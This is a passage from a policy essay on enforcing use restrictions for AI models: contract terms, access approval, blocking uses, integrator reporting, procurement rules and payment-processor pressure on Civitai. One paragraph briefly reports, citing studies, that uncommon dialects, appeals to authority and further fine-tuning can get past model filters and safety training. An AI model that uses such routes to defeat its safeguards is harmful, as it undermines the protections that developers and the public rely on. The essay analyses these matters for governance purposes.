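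This result is weak because all three would end up in the DocML group about one time in ten even if the tool made no difference. One of the three also got access to the tool only near the end because of a technical fault. The DocML group corrected nine planted errors and the other group corrected ten, so the tool did not make the cards more accurate. Bhat and colleagues don't report that anyone removed race from a model after writing about it, which would be the equivalent of taking out the trans fat.

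Disclosure can also give a developer less reason to fix a model, if the developer believes it has passed on the responsibility. In *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, by Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova, 19 legal and civil society experts discussed model cards and similar documents. Their concerns included that the documents might shift responsibility for safe use to end users, and that companies might showcase their most praiseworthy models rather than their riskiest.

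### Limits that someone can test

A limitation is easier to enforce if it specifies a use, a test and a consequence. OpenAI's advice against using Whisper in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts" specifies none of them. The table shows how a hospital could turn the advice into contract terms. The measured error rate comes from Koenecke and colleagues, and the other figures are hypothetical.

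| Part of the limit | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Use | This limit applies to any text that the product writes for a patient's medical record. |
| Known fault | The model sometimes invents text, especially during silences. In a 2023 test it did so in 1.4% of 13,140 short clips. |
| Test | Before launch and after every model update, the vendor compares 3,000 transcripts with clips from real consultations, including silences. If any transcript contains invented text, the vendor does not release the product. |
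| Safeguard | The software keeps the recording until a clinician approves the note, and cannot file a note without approval. |
| Reporting | The vendor reports any invented drug, symptom or diagnosis to the hospital within seven days of learning about it. |
| Consequence | The hospital may suspend the product and withhold payment until the product passes the test again. |

How much a pass shows depends on the number of clips. If the product invented text in one clip in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 clean clips in a row would be about 5% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A pass is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below one in 1,000, provided the clips resemble normal consultations. But a consultation as long as 50 clips could still have nearly a 5% chance of containing invented text, so the clinician's approval matters.

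Each round of such a test would take 100 hours of checking at two minutes per clip, and the vendor would have to repeat it after every update. Keeping the recordings would also create the privacy risk that Nabla wanted to avoid. And a product could pass while still confusing two drugs with similar names, because the test checks only for invented text.

The terms are in the hospital's contract because the hospital can refuse to pay its vendor, while OpenAI has no leverage over companies that download Whisper.

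### Terms that software can read

Developers could also publish their restrictions in a standard machine-readable form. An entry might, for example, show that a model's policy permits hiring decisions only with human review. A host could then warn a customer who picks that model for an automatic recruitment tool, and a programmer's own software could give the same warning before launch. The licence conflict checker built for GitHub projects does something similar with whole licences.

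Since the 1990s, websites have used a file called robots.txt to list which pages automated programs may collect. The file takes little effort to create and is easy to find, but a program can ignore it. A use restriction for an AI model in this form would have the same weakness, since an integrator could describe a recruitment tool as a writing assistant.

Developers would also need to agree on categories, and their current policies differ widely. Klyman considers whether a host could instead apply the strictest rule in each category to every model. That would be simpler to run, but customers would lose uses that their chosen model's developer allows. He found little evidence that hosts were using the available filtering tools to enforce developers' policies. Standard categories might make enforcement easier, but they would not help with conditions such as "appropriate" professional involvement,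 which are at least as hard for software to interpret as for a lawyer.

### Approval before access

A developer that controls access to its model can ask customers what they plan to build before letting them launch it. OpenAI did this after it opened GPT-3, an early language model, to outside companies in 2020.

The review could force real changes. In 2021 OpenAI objected to Project December, a service on which a man had recreated his dead fiancée as a chatbot. According to The Register, OpenAI wanted the service's creator, Jason Rohrer, to stop users from designing their own chatbots and to monitor their conversations. Rohrer refused, partly because the conversations were private, and OpenAI ended his access. The case fits the definition of constraint better than most, but monitoring would have meant using software to scan users' private messages, including those of the grieving man.

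Microsoft uses a similar system, called Limited Access, for some sensitive services. From June 2022, new customers had to apply before using its facial recognition, and existing customers had a year to get approval. Applicants must explain their intended use, and approval covers only that use. Microsoft also withdrew features that claimed to infer a person's emotional state, gender or age from a face, rather than limiting them to approved customers.

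Reviews take a lot of staff time. OpenAI counted more than 300 applications built on GPT-3 in March 2021. At two hours each, reviewing 300 applications would take 600 hours, and reviewing 300,000 would take 600,000 hours, or roughly 300 people working full time for a year. A developer could limit reviews to high-risk uses, as OpenAI now does for law enforcement and some other work, but it would then depend on customers to recognise that their use is high-risk.

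Approval also gives developers power over other companies' businesses. Microsoft has limited facial recognition to customers and partners that its own staff manage, so a small company with a harmless plan may not qualify. Klyman points out that developers write their policies without input from users, and their choices largely reflect their own legal, political and reputational risks. He compares this with social media, where critics accuse companies of enforcing rules unevenly against marginalised groups. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would make this power less arbitrary, though they would add to the cost of approval.

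### Blocking a use

In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, an image generator that ran only on OpenAI's own computers. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists the safeguards OpenAI reported. The company filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names, and checked the finished images. Users had to register, and OpenAI could suspend them. Researchers later got the model to produce some sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used it at scale to make such images of particular individuals.

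Stability AI released Stable Diffusion four months later as an open-weight model. It came with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for sexual images, but anyone who downloaded the model could easily turn the filter off. The training data also contained many sexual images. People soon built derivative models that were good at making sexual images of real people. By September, a technique called DreamBooth let them train a model to reproduce someone's appearance from three to five photographs.

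Both companies had rules on use, so having rules can't explain the difference. But the comparison doesn't show which safeguard mattered most, because the models differed in training data, filters and whether people could modify them.

Filtering the training data is the most useful of these safeguards for open-weight models, because users can't switch it off. They can retrain the model on the missing images, but that takes effort, and Kamachee and colleagues argue that even imperfect obstacles reduce harm. However, filtering can also make a model less capable. When Stability AI filtered the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, users complained that the model drew people badly, and the company loosened the filter within weeks.

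Blocks on requests can also stop useful work. Klyman notes that Meta's policy for Llama 2 prohibited uses related to operating "heavy machinery" but didn't define the term. A broad reading could cover a robotics company that uses the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands. Meta could choose not to enforce a written rule against a harmless project, but an automatic block would stop the project. Bans on drug-related content can similarly obstruct charities that help drug users reduce their risks.

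Strict enforcement can also hinder safety researchers. Klyman cites a review of seven major developers, which found that none had a comprehensive exemption for researchers. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter opposing disproportionate enforcement against such researchers. Developers could reduce this problem by giving vetted researchers accounts with fewer blocks, as Anthropic does for some work in biology and cybersecurity.

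Determined users still find ways around blocks. According to studies Klyman cites, uncommon dialects and appeals to authority can get past filters, and customers can weaken a model's safety training by training the model further through the developer's own service. Blocks are therefore better at preventing casual or accidental misuse than at stopping people who put sustained effort into getting around them.

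### Reports from integrators

The integrator may have records that show whether a claims handler really reviewed a chatbot's decision, which a filter can't detect. A developer could require regular figures on high-risk decisions as a condition of access. Suppose the software company behind the insurer's chatbot reported that staff had approved 9,990 of 10,000 proposed refusals and spent an average of four seconds on each. The developer would then have good reason to doubt that the human review was meaningful.

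US government contracts have begun to include reporting duties, though the information goes to the buyer. The General Services Administration's final AI clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's safeguards, makes its outputs more biased or degrades its performance. They must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The duties also apply to subcontractors that handle government data.

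With a seven-day reporting deadline, an agency could stop using a chatbot soon after an update removed a safeguard. But the contractor can only report changes it knows about, and the model's developer may not tell it about every change.

The main objection to reporting is surveillance, because an integrator has to keep records of what its users do in order to count reviews and incidents. Klyman warns that close monitoring can lead to privacy breaches if companies protect the data poorly. Sending totals to the developer instead of conversations would reduce this risk, but an auditor would still need some of the underlying records to check them.

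Integrators also have a commercial reason to resist. Sixteen of the 30 policies Klyman studied prohibited customers from using the model to build a competing service. An integrator may not want to tell a potential competitor how many customers it has and what they do. An independent auditor could collect the figures and give the developer only what it needs to enforce its rules, but someone would have to pay the auditor.

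### Buyers who demand the documents

A large customer can ask for documentation before it signs. In December 2025 Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told US federal agencies to request four things whenever they invite bids for a large language model:

- the acceptable use policy
- a model card, system card or data card
- guides that help users work with the model properly
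- a way for users to report problematic outputs

Vought, the director of the White House budget office, was implementing President Trump's order against "woke AI". Agencies were to use the documents to check that models were truthful and politically neutral, not to keep their own use within what the developer intended. Agencies may also use the documents to compare bids more generally if they announce this in advance. The memo does not cover national security systems, and agencies are not required to apply it to free open-source models. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

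The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turns the memo into more demanding contract terms. Purchasing staff should specify the intended use, its operational boundaries and minimum accuracy levels. Contractors must document known limitations, including subjects on which the system is less reliable, and explain them to end users. They must also give advance notice of changes likely to affect accuracy or safety.

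If a contractor doesn't fix a violation in time, the department may withhold payment, suspend some of the system's functions or end the contract. It can also record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluation, which may hurt future bids. Few model cards attach such consequences to their limitation statements. In Ontario, a medical scribe could score zero on accuracy and still win approval, which a minimum accuracy level would have prevented.

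The department's rules don't cover its management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of its national laboratories. The rules are also too new for anyone to know whether officials will withhold money. Even if a contractor supplies all the documents, an official may file them without reading them, as could happen with a hospital committee's checklist.

Buyers' interests may conflict with a developer's restrictions. The final General Services Administration clause lets the government run its own tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and suspend a model at any time. But the clause also takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, so an agency can insist on reading a developer's policy while overriding parts of it.

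Smaller vendors may struggle to meet a large buyer's demands. The law firm Baker Botts, commenting on the clause's March draft, described a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to vouch for the model developer's compliance, although its only agreement with the developer was a standard online contract it could not negotiate. The final version asks contractors to use "best efforts" when they vet subcontractors, which is more realistic but gives the buyer weaker assurance.

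### Pressure from payment companies

Payment companies can pressure a site that hosts a model even when the model's developer has no control over it. Civitai, the model-sharing site where Hawkins and colleagues found most of the deepfake models they identified, depended on card payments for memberships and image-generation credits.

In April 2025 Civitai banned several kinds of content and made material showing real people harder to find and earn money from. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributes the changes to pressure from payment companies. The site lost its card processor anyway, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that card payments would stop on 23 May. Civitai then banned all models designed to reproduce real people's likenesses, citing payment companies and new laws, according to 404 Media's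 *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The site's rules had already prohibited sexual images of real people without their consent, so the threat to its income apparently had more effect than the earlier prohibition.

Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed the banned models, and volunteers used the time to organise an archive. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. Biometric Update reports that old requests for deepfakes, and the responses to them, stayed on Civitai.

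Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight sites for image models that their makers openly advertised for purposes the sites' policies prohibited or restricted. They found 23,947, counting copies and versions separately. About 12% remained available through CivArchive, an archive with no content policy, after the original host had banned them. Many models appeared there on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules.

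The researchers could not count models that had disappeared completely, so the 12% is not the failure rate of bans. Many models do seem to have disappeared, since the researchers found only 935 models of real people across all eight sites, whereas Hawkins and colleagues had found almost 35,000 before the ban. The two studies searched in different ways, so the true decline could be much smaller than the difference between these counts. Even so, a model that moves to an obscure archive is harder for a casual user to find.

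Payment companies are blunt and unaccountable regulators. Civitai's April bans covered some fetishes that are legal for adults to depict, and users had no say in the decision. Klyman warns that broad bans on sexual content can also hurt sex workers, who can no longer make consensual images of themselves, while people who ignore the rules keep making images without consent. Payment companies also have no influence over someone who downloads a free model and runs it at home.
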